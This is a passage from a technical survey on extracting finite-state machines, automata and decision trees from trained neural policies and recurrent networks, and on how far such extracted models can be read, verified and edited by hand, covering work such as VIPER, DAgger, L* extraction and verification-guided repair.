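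| Lunar Lander, longer codes | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.4 | 19 |

Cutting branches removes every decision point from all seven Atari machines without lowering any of their scores. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with shorter codes, although the Space Invaders machine then started with 102 decision points. Each machine becomes an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions that it carries out regardless of what is on the screen. The Pong machine keeps only the branch through state 275 and still scores 21 points.

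This seems to contradict Koul and colleagues' conclusion that the Pong policy needs only the screen, not memory. But in a deterministic game, a machine can track its position in the game from the screen or by keeping a count in memory, and the recordings don't show which the network uses.

### Idle rules and fixed lists

Sending every round of Pong through state 275 makes no difference to the score, even though it removes the choice at state 197. Someone who wanted to change how the policy plays would naturally start with that choice, because it is the only decision in the diagram, the machine makes it in every round, and the saliency map suggests that it concerns the ball. The diagram doesn't show that the choice is unnecessary, and Danesh and colleagues stress that finding unnecessary decision points takes trials as well as inspection of the graph. An editor therefore has to run the policy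 after each change. This is quick with an Atari emulator, but checking the 102 decision points in Space Invaders would take at least 102 replays, and a physical robot would need far longer for as many trials.

Danesh and colleagues point out that pruning a branch may change how the agent plays even when its score stays the same, because the actions on two branches can differ. If an edit is meant to, say, keep a robot away from people, the score may be the wrong thing to check.

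Pruning is also an unusually easy edit. It sends the machine down a path it already has, and it succeeds if nothing gets worse. Most edits are supposed to make the agent do something new, and the open-loop machines are badly suited to that. If someone changes one paddle movement in the middle of the Breakout list, the ball may bounce off at a different angle or miss the paddle altogether. The remaining movements are still timed for the ball's original path, so the edit can take effect at the intended moment and ruin everything after it.

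An edit to the minimized machine changes behavior in too many situations, but keeping the branches wouldn't help much, because an edit to the full machine would change behavior in too few. In the Ms. Pac-Man machine, most branches occur only once in an episode, and no transition occurs more than four times. The machine has no general rule about ghosts that a person could change, so they would have to write the same correction separately for each moment when a ghost comes close. The first correction would probably change the game enough that the later moments never arise.

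The pruning results apply to the extracted machine, and the original network may work differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that an agent can act like the machine extracted from it without working that way internally. The network might well respond to the screen if the game took an unfamiliar turn, but a deterministic game never takes one.

### When chance is involved

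Every deterministic game can be played from a fixed list of actions, so one could dismiss the Atari result. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network doesn't have to learn such a list, and that most of theirs didn't, since six of the seven machines had decision points before pruning. They had expected the networks to use the screen to find a more compact and general policy. Their reply is fair as far as understanding these networks goes, but it leaves open whether policies trained with more randomness would also have so many idle rules.

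The control tasks suggest that they might not. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart from a random starting position. The pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right, switching from left to right when the pole's velocity rises above a threshold. In Acrobot, the pruned machine applies torque in one direction until the lower link stops rising, and then in the other. A person can understand both rules, largely because the inputs are a few named measurements instead of thousands of pixels.

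Even here, the threshold is in the encoder, not the transition table. Danesh and colleagues estimated it from a plot of the recorded decisions. To make the cart push right slightly earlier, an editor would have to replace the code for "above the threshold" with a handwritten test of the pole's velocity.

In Lunar Lander, pruning removes only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from the other. At the first decision point, different branches fire the main, left or right engine, and the most important inputs are the horizontal and vertical velocity, which makes sense for a landing. Some of the remaining decision points may not matter, because scores vary from one landing to the next and the test may have rejected some harmless cuts. Minimization gives much smaller machines, but they score only 165 and 147, well below the pruned ones.

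In preliminary experiments with Atari games that include randomness, the method didn't produce machines that were easy to analyse. Episodes shared some states, but most states occurred in only one episode. Danesh and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The rounding or the reductions may fail to bring out a simpler structure that the network does have. Or the network may really work this way, storing many nearly fixed action sequences from training and following whichever one best matches the current situation.

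Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives an older reason to take the first explanation seriously. It showed that extraction from recurrent networks can produce illusory finite-state descriptions when a network is sensitive to small differences in its starting conditions and researchers divide its continuous states into discrete ones. Large sets of unconnected states could be partly an artefact of this kind.

The second explanation is harder to assess. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that still outperforms the human baseline when the game randomly ignores some of its actions during both training and testing. A single fixed list of actions would soon stop matching the state of such a game, so Atari agents in general don't depend on one. But an agent that has a large stock of lists and keeps switching to the closest match might still play well. The first explanation would be much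 better for an editor, because a better extraction method could then recover general rules, whereas under the second the network has no such rules to extract.

### Later extraction methods

More recent methods make the machines smaller. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies three weaknesses of the quantized bottleneck. The number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the length of the code, memory updates can't be random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. The paper's method produces controllers with only three memory states for a set of planning problems, and most of these controllers perform nearly as well as the original networks.

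A controller with few memory states can still have many rules, because it has an entry for every pair of memory state and observation. With three memory states, a maze problem with 22 observations needs 66 entries, which a person could read through in a few minutes. A pursuit problem with the same number of memory states but about 158,000 observations needs some 474,000 entries.

The newer methods still group states without regard to what they mean to a person. One of the two extraction methods in *Finite-State Controllers* merges histories that lead to statistically similar actions, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* groups hidden states that lie close together in the network's memory. Either method could group situations that an editor would want to treat differently.

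Testing an edit could be much easier, however, because the planning problems come with a complete formal model, which a model checker can use to calculate exactly how well a controller performs. *Finite-State Controllers* evaluates the extracted controllers this way, but the same calculation would work after someone changed an entry by hand. It would give the edit's exact effect on the expected result without replaying hundreds of episodes, provided the model is accurate and the calculated result is the one that matters to the editor.

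## Michalenko et al.: recurrent networks compared with minimal automata

Michalenko and colleagues train networks on tasks for which they already know the correct automaton. This avoids a problem with the machines extracted from Atari policies, where it is hard to tell whether an odd feature comes from the network or from the extraction. Their networks only accept or reject strings, but the results are relevant to editing because they show how closely a network's memory matches an automaton that a person could read and change.

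### The experiment

The researchers randomly generate regular expressions, which are compact patterns that each describe a regular language, and compute each language's minimal automaton. They do this for about 500 languages, whose automata have up to 14 states. For each language, they train a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of which belong to the language.

The language (ab)*, for example, contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. Its minimal automaton has three states. It starts in "expects a", which is an accepting state. The letter a takes it to "expects b", and b takes it back. Any wrong letter takes it to a dead state that it never leaves, so it rejects the string.

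Michalenko and colleagues run the network and the automaton on the same strings and record the hidden state h and the automaton's state q after every symbol. They then train a decoder f, a classifier that guesses q from h. Its decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the guess is right, averaged over all strings. For one string of T symbols, this share is

(1/T) Σₜ 1[f(hₜ₊₁) = qₜ₊₁],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

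A second measure, transitional accuracy, tests whether the decoded states follow the automaton's rules. It takes the decoder's guess before a symbol aₜ, applies the automaton's transition function δ to that guess, and compares the result with the decoder's next guess:

(1/T) Σₜ 1[f(hₜ₊₁) = δ(f(hₜ), aₜ)].

The two measures can give different results. Suppose the network has read a, and the decoder wrongly guesses "expects a". The next letter is b, and the decoder correctly guesses "expects a". This second guess counts as a success for decoding accuracy but a failure for transitional accuracy, because reading b in the state "expects a" should lead to the dead state.

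### Merging states until the decoder succeeds

Michalenko et al. tried two linear decoders, which separate the automaton's states with flat boundaries, and two kinds of nonlinear decoder, including multilayer networks of several sizes. They found no statistically significant difference between them. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell for every decoder as the automata grew.

Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were tracking a coarser machine than the minimal automaton. They call such a machine an abstraction and build it by merging states of the automaton into "superstates". Its coarseness is the number of merges, so three merges turn a 14-state automaton into an abstraction with 11 states and a coarseness of three. They use the same two accuracy measures as before, but now count a guess as right if it falls in the correct superstate.

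To choose the merges, the researchers use a greedy algorithm:

1. Consider every pair of current states and work out the decoding accuracy if those two were merged.
2. Merge the pair that gives the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat until only two states remain.

For an automaton with 14 states, the algorithm considers 454 candidate merges, while there are about 191 million ways to group the states. It can miss the best grouping, but its first few merges were the same for networks of different sizes.

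Merging states makes decoding easier whether or not the network itself merges them, since a decoder with only one state to choose from is always right. Michalenko et al. therefore compared their merges with random ones, and theirs gave higher accuracy at the same coarseness. Merging a few states was generally enough to bring decoding accuracy to 90 percent, and transitional accuracy was also high for machines with low coarseness.

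The merges often make sense to a person. In a language of simple email addresses, the first states to merge include two that read a run of letters from a to d at different places in the address. Two merges were enough for good accuracy. In a language of dates, the algorithm tends to merge states for the same position in the string.

### Editing a merged machine

In the automaton for (ab)*, suppose the decoder can't distinguish the states "expects a" and "expects b", and the algorithm merges them into one state, "live". The letter a can then lead either back to "live" (from "expects a") or to the dead state (from "expects b"). The letter b is ambiguous in the same way. Michalenko and colleagues treat a merged machine as a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts a string if at least one of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. "Live" is accepting because "expects a" was, and every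 string of a's and b's has a path that stays in "live", so the merged machine accepts every string.

To allow strings that stop after an a, such as aba, a person could mark the state "expects b" as accepting in the original automaton. The merged machine has no such state, and it already accepts aba, along with bbb. To allow the letter c in place of b, they would add one transition on c from "expects b" in the original automaton. In the merged machine, that transition would have to start from "live", which would allow a c anywhere.

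Merging states can add strings to the language that a machine accepts, but it never removes any. A person who reads the merged machine therefore sees a more permissive rule than the original automaton's, and can't restrict it without first splitting a superstate.

### Merged states and mistakes

The networks themselves may not merge these states. For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation of the string is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network with exactly the same hidden state for both would classify every continuation the same way, so it would sometimes be wrong. A network that never makes mistakes must therefore represent the two states differently, even if a decoder can't find the difference.

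Michalenko and colleagues favour the view that the networks merge states, because even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training data without error. Their networks also had to reach only a threshold accuracy, so they could make some mistakes. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) found a similar connection in transformers. The transformers learned two languages perfectly, and a linear classifier could separate the states of both automata. On a third language they reached at most 98.3 percent accuracy, and their representations of its states overlapped.

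Michalenko and colleagues may have encouraged such merges by making their rejected training strings by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones. Suppose an email address consists of letters, an @, more letters, a dot and a few final letters, and a network uses the same state for the letters before and after the @. It will wrongly accept an address with no @ or with two. But reordering an accepted address leaves exactly one @, so these mistakes never show up in training. The network still rejects a string in which the dot comes before the @, because it doesn't accept an @ after a dot.

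Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a network that made this kind of mistake. It classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings of email addresses and near misses without error, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @. It made this mistake even though their near misses were more varied, with up to nine characters added, removed, changed or moved.

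### The decoder and the network

Even with a perfect decoder and no merges, editing the automaton would not change the network. The network's own output layer uses the hidden state to determine whether to accept a string. The decoder takes the same hidden state as input, but its output does not go back into the network. If a person redirects an arrow in the automaton for (ab)*, the network will accept and reject the same strings as before, and only the automaton's accuracy as a description of the network will change.

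The gap is wider than for the machines of Koul and colleagues, because this automaton never came from the network at all.

A person who wants a different recogniser could edit the automaton and use it without the network. To change the network, they could retrain it on strings generated from the edited automaton. This would not be a direct edit, and they would still not know whether the network had learned the new rule or, as with the email addresses, only a rule that fits the examples.

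### Extracting an automaton by asking questions

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right automaton in advance. Weiss and colleagues extract one by using the network as the teacher for L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton through two types of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language, which the network answers by classifying the string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a string that the automaton misclassifies.

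L* puts two strings in different states once it finds an ending that causes one to be accepted and the other rejected. For (ab)*, the empty string and a belong in different states because adding b to the empty string gives b, which the network should reject, while adding b to a gives ab, which it should accept. The greedy merging algorithm lacks this check because it merges states based on the decoder's accuracy, not on what happens later in the string.

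A network can't answer an equivalence query, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state, and explore this automaton alongside the one L* has proposed. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's own classification shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two. The process stops when the two automata are equivalent or time runs out.

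The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. One of these grammars is (ab)* with different letters, so a network that learns this language can distinguish the two live states. The method also recovered the exact automaton behind the training data in 36 of 54 further runs on random languages. In one run it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

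Extraction with L* works less well when the network has learned something complicated. After almost three minutes on the email network, L* had produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network does. The counterexamples were still useful because they exposed mistakes that the test set had missed.

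Unlike a decoder, this method produces an automaton that can classify strings in place of the network. Edits to the automaton take effect only if it replaces the network. Otherwise, it can only help predict what the network will do.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* shows how such predictions can fail. It applies the same approach to small one-layer transformers, using their activations just before the output as the state space. On one task, parity, the transformer had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The method extracted the correct automaton in two of three runs. Yet on strings of 100 symbols, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions the extracted machines matched the transformers' answers only 49.6 percent of the time. A reader of the extracted automaton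 would conclude that the transformer had learned parity, but it had learned it only for short strings.

The same paper trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the equivalent of (ab)*, the extracted machine lacked the dead state because no training string had reached it. That machine would have no place for a rule about what to do after a wrong letter, and neither would the merged machine, though for a different reason.

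### Checking that a network and an automaton agree

A proof that an automaton and a network always agree would at least let a person trust the automaton as a description of the network. Weiss and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee this, because its two automata can agree with each other and still disagree with the network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that for some types of network, no algorithm can provide such a guarantee.

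Their results concern recurrent language models, which give every string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. The networks have one hidden layer and rational parameters, and their hidden units can store numbers of unlimited precision. Some results require the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others allow any computable activation function but require the network to be consistent, meaning that the weights it gives to strings are probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings.

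| Network | Automaton | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, consistent or not | Probabilistic or weighted | Do they give every string the same weight? | Undecidable |
| ReLU, consistent or not | Probabilistic or weighted | Do they give the same weight to every string of up to m symbols? | EXP-hard |
| ReLU, consistent or not | Ordinary deterministic | Does the automaton accept any string to which the network gives a weight of at least c? | Undecidable |
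| Any computable activation, consistent | Probabilistic | Do their probabilities for some string differ by more than c? | Decidable |
| Any computable activation, consistent | Probabilistic | Do they differ by more than c for some string of up to N symbols? | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case. The proof of the first result uses an earlier finding that a network of this kind can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden units' values. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that reads strings of a's while it simulates a program. The network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ until the program stops, when the weights change. A one-state automaton can give every such string the same weight, so the two are equivalent only if the program never stops. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm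 can determine this for every program.

The comparison becomes decidable for consistent networks because their string probabilities sum to 1. An algorithm can go through the strings one by one until the checked strings account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both the network and the automaton. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c in either model, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than c. This may take extremely long, and the NP-hardness result means that there is probably no efficient method even when the strings have a maximum length.

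Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly. A network with 50 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. One could in principle compare it with another automaton, but going through all its possible states would be infeasible. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that their NP-hardness result still holds when each hidden unit and weight has only two bits.

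In practice, people test networks on samples, and the results depend heavily on which samples they choose. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise balanced parentheses and gave two versions of L* 400 seconds each to extract an automaton from it. The version that searched for errors with random strings produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87.12 percent of the training strings. The version that used their second automaton produced one that handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed on 99.98 percent. It also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

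### Automata in transformers and language-model agents

Recent studies have looked for automata inside transformers and tested whether the states they find affect the output. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members and write the running result after each step. The matching automaton has 60 states and 60 input symbols, so it has 3,600 transitions. They replaced the activations of individual components with activations from a different input and found that the later layers largely determine the next state. They could assign 90.0 percent of the neurons in the last of these layers to a particular state, and 79.6 and 38.7 percent in the two layers before it.

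These neurons are part of the network, so changing them would change what it does, but editing a single rule this way would be hard. Sixty of the 3,600 transitions lead to each state, and a typical neuron responds to many of the 60 that lead to its state. To redirect one transition, a person would have to change many neurons' responses to one combination of state and symbol without disturbing the other 59 transitions.

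Researchers can also force a network into a chosen state. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. He grouped the activations into four clusters and replaced the activation at one position with the average for a target state. He then measured how far the output was from the correct prediction for that state by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, the replacement reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the symbols revealed little about the state, the replacement no longer had this selective effect. Even a successful replacement changes only the network's state at one moment, not the rule for what follows.

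The same study gives a reason for caution about decoders. In the easiest setting, transition probabilities estimated from a trained transformer's clusters had an error of 0.114, compared with 0.120 for an untrained transformer and 0.379 for shuffled labels. The states were recoverable mainly because the input already contained enough information to identify them. Michalenko and colleagues use random merges as a baseline but not untrained networks, so some of their decoding accuracy could have the same cause.

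Automaton states can also be decoded accurately from agents that act. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) pairs a network that chooses actions with a sequence model, the predictor, and gives the agent tasks defined by formal rules. A linear classifier recovered the state of the task's automaton from the predictor's hidden state with 99.63 and 99.55 percent accuracy on two tasks for a four-legged robot. On a grid task whose rule requires counting, accuracy averaged 94.12 percent and varied a lot between runs. The classifier shows how far the agent has got in its task but, like the decoders of Michalenko and colleagues, does not affect the next action.

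*PrefixGuard* (2026) uses extracted automata to monitor language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. A recurrent network reads the record of an agent's steps and estimates the risk that the agent will soon fail. The matching automata average between 5.0 and 32.3 states, depending on the benchmark and how far ahead they predict. They retain 90.9 percent of the network's score on a standard measure of how well it ranks risks. In one failed run, the automaton reached a state with an estimated risk of 0.965 at the thirteenth step, and a person can trace the steps that led there. Editing an automaton that issues the warnings will change when they appear, but not the agent's own policy.

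## Bastani et al.: decision trees distilled from neural policies

Bastani and colleagues avoid two of the problems that make extracted automata hard to edit. The inputs to their decision trees are named measurements, such as a ball's position, so a person can tell what each test means. The finished tree also chooses the actions itself, whereas *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a tree only as a stand-in for explaining an agent.

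Bastani et al. found a fault in a decision tree built by their algorithm, VIPER, and repaired it by hand. Such edits are still hard because the trees are large and an edit changes which states the policy visits.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

The obvious way to distil a neural policy into a decision tree is to record the states it visits and the action it takes in each, then fit the tree to these pairs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often fails. The recordings contain only states that the neural policy visits, so once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach a state for which it has no examples and make further mistakes there.

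Suppose the copy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, an episode has T steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The copy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, this is 40, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

More recordings don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The kart kept falling off no matter how many laps a human expert drove, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the program trained to copy it never saw what to do right next to one and often got stuck there.

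Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects states from the learner's own runs:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on its states and actions.
2. Run the new policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

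A policy that gets stuck next to an obstacle therefore soon gets many examples of how the expert would get past it. After 15 rounds of training in Super Tux Kart, DAgger's policy never fell off the track.

### How VIPER weights the states

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. VIPER uses the oracle's Q-values to tell them apart. It gives each state s the weight

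w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the state under the oracle and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. The weight is therefore the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and following the oracle afterwards.

Suppose two states have two actions each. In the first, the oracle's action is worth 10 and the other is worth 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, the values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER draws a new training set from the collected data in proportion to the weights. If both states occur equally often in the data, it will draw the second 100 times as often as the first.

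VIPER then fits a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that starts with all the examples in one node. CART tries thresholds on every feature, picks the split that best separates the actions, and repeats this in each of the two new nodes. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a node is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of examples with action k. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two actions and 0 if all the examples have the same action. Each leaf takes the most common action among its examples.

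Suppose the oracle goes left in the first state and right in the second, but the tree is too small to separate them. With equal numbers of examples, the two actions are tied under CART. After the weighting, "right" has about 100 times the weight of "left", so the tree outputs "right" for both states. This incurs a loss of 0.1 in the first state but avoids a loss of 10 in the second.

The weight depends on the worst action, which may not be the one that a tree is likely to confuse with the best. In a state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10 even if the tree only confuses the first two actions. For oracles without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gives to each action.

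Bastani et al. prove that a general version of the method, Q-DAgger, comes close to the oracle's return if its training loss is low. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental. In Atari Pong, the smallest VIPER tree that won every point (a return of 21) had 769 nodes, while DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967. For a return of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

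VIPER uses few tests on states in which the old reward hardly depends on the action, which can make the tree harder to edit if the edit concerns those states. For example, a robot vacuum's reward might not depend on whether it passes a sleeping dog on the left or the right. Its tree might then have no test for the dog's position, and an editor who cares which side the vacuum passes on would have to add one.

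### The trees and what Bastani and colleagues proved about them

The table shows the results of Bastani and colleagues' experiments. In the first cart-pole task, the cart has to move to the right while balancing the pole. In the second, it has to keep the pole upright without moving off.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Return of the tree | Return of the oracle | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
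| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the inputs can change at five states without changing the action |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The paddle never misses (after a repair) |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | 200 | Not reported | The system returns to rest from small deviations |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

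The inputs to the Atari Pong tree are measurements taken from the screen image, including the position and velocity of the ball and the position of the paddle. For each of five random states, Bastani et al. calculated how much all the inputs could change before the tree would choose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. They also ran Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a network for the same game. It took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

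A tree can have this property, called robustness, and still play badly, since a policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust. Proving that a policy never loses requires a model of how the game works. Bastani and colleagues didn't have one for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and a paddle at the bottom has to catch it.

In toy Pong, the ball moves in straight lines and the tree takes the same action throughout each leaf, so the rules for getting from one state to the next are linear within each of a finite number of regions. Bastani and colleagues wrote these rules as a logical formula and used the solver Z3 to look for a starting state from which the paddle would miss. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half must be back there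 within 40 steps if the paddle doesn't miss it. If the ball returns in time from every starting state in the upper half, it will do so again after each return, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

The cart-pole proofs are more limited. The proof for the moving cart uses a linear approximation of the physics, and the proof for the balancing cart uses a more accurate polynomial approximation. The second proof guarantees recovery only from states in which each of the four measurements is within 0.03 of zero.

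### A fault that the researchers repaired by hand

The toy Pong tree scored the maximum of 250 in tests, but Z3 found a starting state from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. The original network didn't lose from this state, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it may have had other faults.

Bastani et al. used the counterexample to find a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, then added a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Z3 found no way for the edited tree to lose. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked without any change to the tree, which Z3 confirmed. The paper's introduction mentions only the longer paddle, so a reader could easily miss the edit.

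The first tree for the cart-pole balancing task earned the maximum return but wasn't stable, and neither was the network it came from. Bastani and colleagues replaced this tree rather than editing it. They extracted the new one from a different oracle, one from control theory with stability guarantees, at least for a linear approximation of the system.

Araki and colleagues' description of this work as "difficult to manipulate" is therefore too strong, at least for a small tree. But conditions were favourable for the toy Pong repair. The solver provided an example of the fault, the inputs had clear meanings, the aim was to do the same task better, and the people who made the edit had invented the method. They left automatic repair to future work.

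Adding a node at the top is useful because the new rule applies before any of the old ones. Keeping the paddle still while the ball is in the opponent's half was a hard edit to make in the extracted Pong machine. In the 769-node tree, a person can do it by adding one test of the ball's horizontal position at the top, with the action "stay" on one side and the entire old tree on the other, without reading any of the existing nodes. The paddle will stay still as intended, but the edited policy may still lose points, because the paddle will often be in an unusual place when the ball comes back and the old tree takes over.

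### Why an edit reaches further than its leaf

A result from the same paper, Lemma 2.1, shows how to calculate the cost of such side effects. Let π(s) be the action that a policy π takes in state s. Measured by the oracle's values, the loss from this one action is V(s) − Q(s, π(s)). Let ℓ(π) be the average of this loss over the states that π visits in an episode of T steps. Then

(return of the oracle) − (return of π) = T × ℓ(π).

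The proof uses the fact that Q(s, π(s)) is the reward at the current step plus the expected value of the next state. On average, the loss at a step is therefore the value of the current state, minus the reward, minus the value of the next state. When we add up these losses over an episode, the value of each later state cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The sum is the value of the starting state, which is the oracle's return, minus the total reward that π collects.

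The average covers the states that π visits. Editing the tree creates a new policy, whose average covers the states it visits instead. An unedited leaf can then reduce performance much more than before.

For example, suppose a delivery robot drives through a corridor for 200 steps per episode. Its tree has a leaf for driving right beside the wall, and the action there is slightly wrong, losing 0.5 units of return per visit. The robot is beside the wall only 2 percent of the time, so this leaf reduces the return by 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2 units per episode. Someone then edits a different leaf so that the robot keeps to the side when it meets people. The new rule works, but the robot now spends 30 percent of its time beside the wall. The unchanged wall leaf now reduces the return by 200 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 units per episode.

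Inspecting the edited leaf or the wall leaf, which was acceptable until the edit, would not reveal this problem. The loss per visit may also be greater than it looks, because VIPER had little data for states its trees rarely visited during training. The edited robot is in a similar position to the copy of the Mario player next to an obstacle.

DAgger was designed for this situation, but it isn't much help to an editor. The editor could run the edited tree, collect the new states and label them with the oracle's actions. But the oracle still follows the old policy, so in the states the edit was meant to change, the label would be the action the editor had just removed. The editor would have to exclude those states from the new training data or train a new oracle for the changed task.

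With several agents, an edit to one tree can affect the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams. Its simpler method trains each agent's tree while the original neural policies control all the other agents. The other method grows the trees together, accounting for the other agents' likely actions. With either method, editing one agent's tree changes the situations its teammates face. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) distils trees for traffic signals at seven intersections in Ingolstadt. If an engineer edited one of these trees to give longer green phases, the next intersection could receive traffic in a pattern that was rare in its own tree's training data.

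A proof can avoid the problem of shifting states by covering every state that matters. The toy Pong proof covers every paddle position when the ball is in the upper half, so it doesn't matter where the edited tree tends to leave the paddle. Bastani and colleagues therefore only had to rerun the solver after their edit.

### Repairs in heating systems and vehicles

Other researchers have since used verification to make larger repairs. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) distilled trees for heating and cooling a building from a controller that plans with a learned model of the building's temperature. They required the target temperature to be above the room's temperature whenever the room is too cold, and below it whenever the room is too warm. Their program checks each leaf's target against the temperatures the leaf covers, which it works out from the tests on the path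 to that leaf.

The tree for a building in Tucson had 3,291 nodes, and 88 of its leaves broke the rule for cold rooms. The program changed the targets in those leaves to the middle of the comfort range. The tree for Pittsburgh had 1,199 nodes and needed no corrections. Nobody had to read either tree, because the rule was precise enough for a program to apply.

The corrections guarantee only that the system will push the temperature in the right direction. An and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the risk of pushing it too far. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a room only half a degree too warm can become too cold within one 15-minute step if the controller cools it as much as possible while the weather is also cooling it. They estimate by sampling that the Tucson policy keeps the room comfortable with a probability of 95.1 percent, but they don't compare the building's performance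 before and after the 88 corrections.

A rule about a single step is easy to enforce leaf by leaf, but many faults start earlier. A car about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so correcting its last action wouldn't help. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method for such cases. It works on controllers that aren't trees but, like trees, divide the possible states into boxes and take one action in each.

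ReachECO calculates step by step which states the controller could reach. If any of these is unsafe, it looks for other actions that would avoid that state. If there are none, it goes back a step and tries again. If two repairs require different actions in the same box, it looks for a combination that works. After each repair, it recalculates the reachable states from the earliest step that the change affects, because the changed controller may reach new states.

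Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers in this way and proved that none of them would hit the car in front. When they supplied the situations that inevitably lead to a crash, the method changed the action in about 8 percent of the boxes. Retraining the same type of controller on examples of its failures also made it provably safe, but changed the action in about 97 percent. After the repairs, the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

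In another test, a controller for a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but ReachECO had to change 39 boxes before it could prove the controller safe. The sampled runs had almost never reached several of these boxes. The original controller may have been unsafe there in rare cases, or those changes may have been unnecessary, since the verifier overestimates the set of states that the car can reach.

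This is the most complete method so far for editing one rule without unexpected effects elsewhere. It requires a model of the environment and a formal definition of "unsafe", and Kresse and colleagues have tested it only on systems with a few state variables. It guarantees that the controller is safe, but not that it will do whatever else the editor intended.

### How small a tree can be

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can follow the path to any one leaf but can't keep the whole policy in mind or easily tell which leaves produce a given behavior. Some of this complexity comes from the game, and the way VIPER builds trees may add to it.

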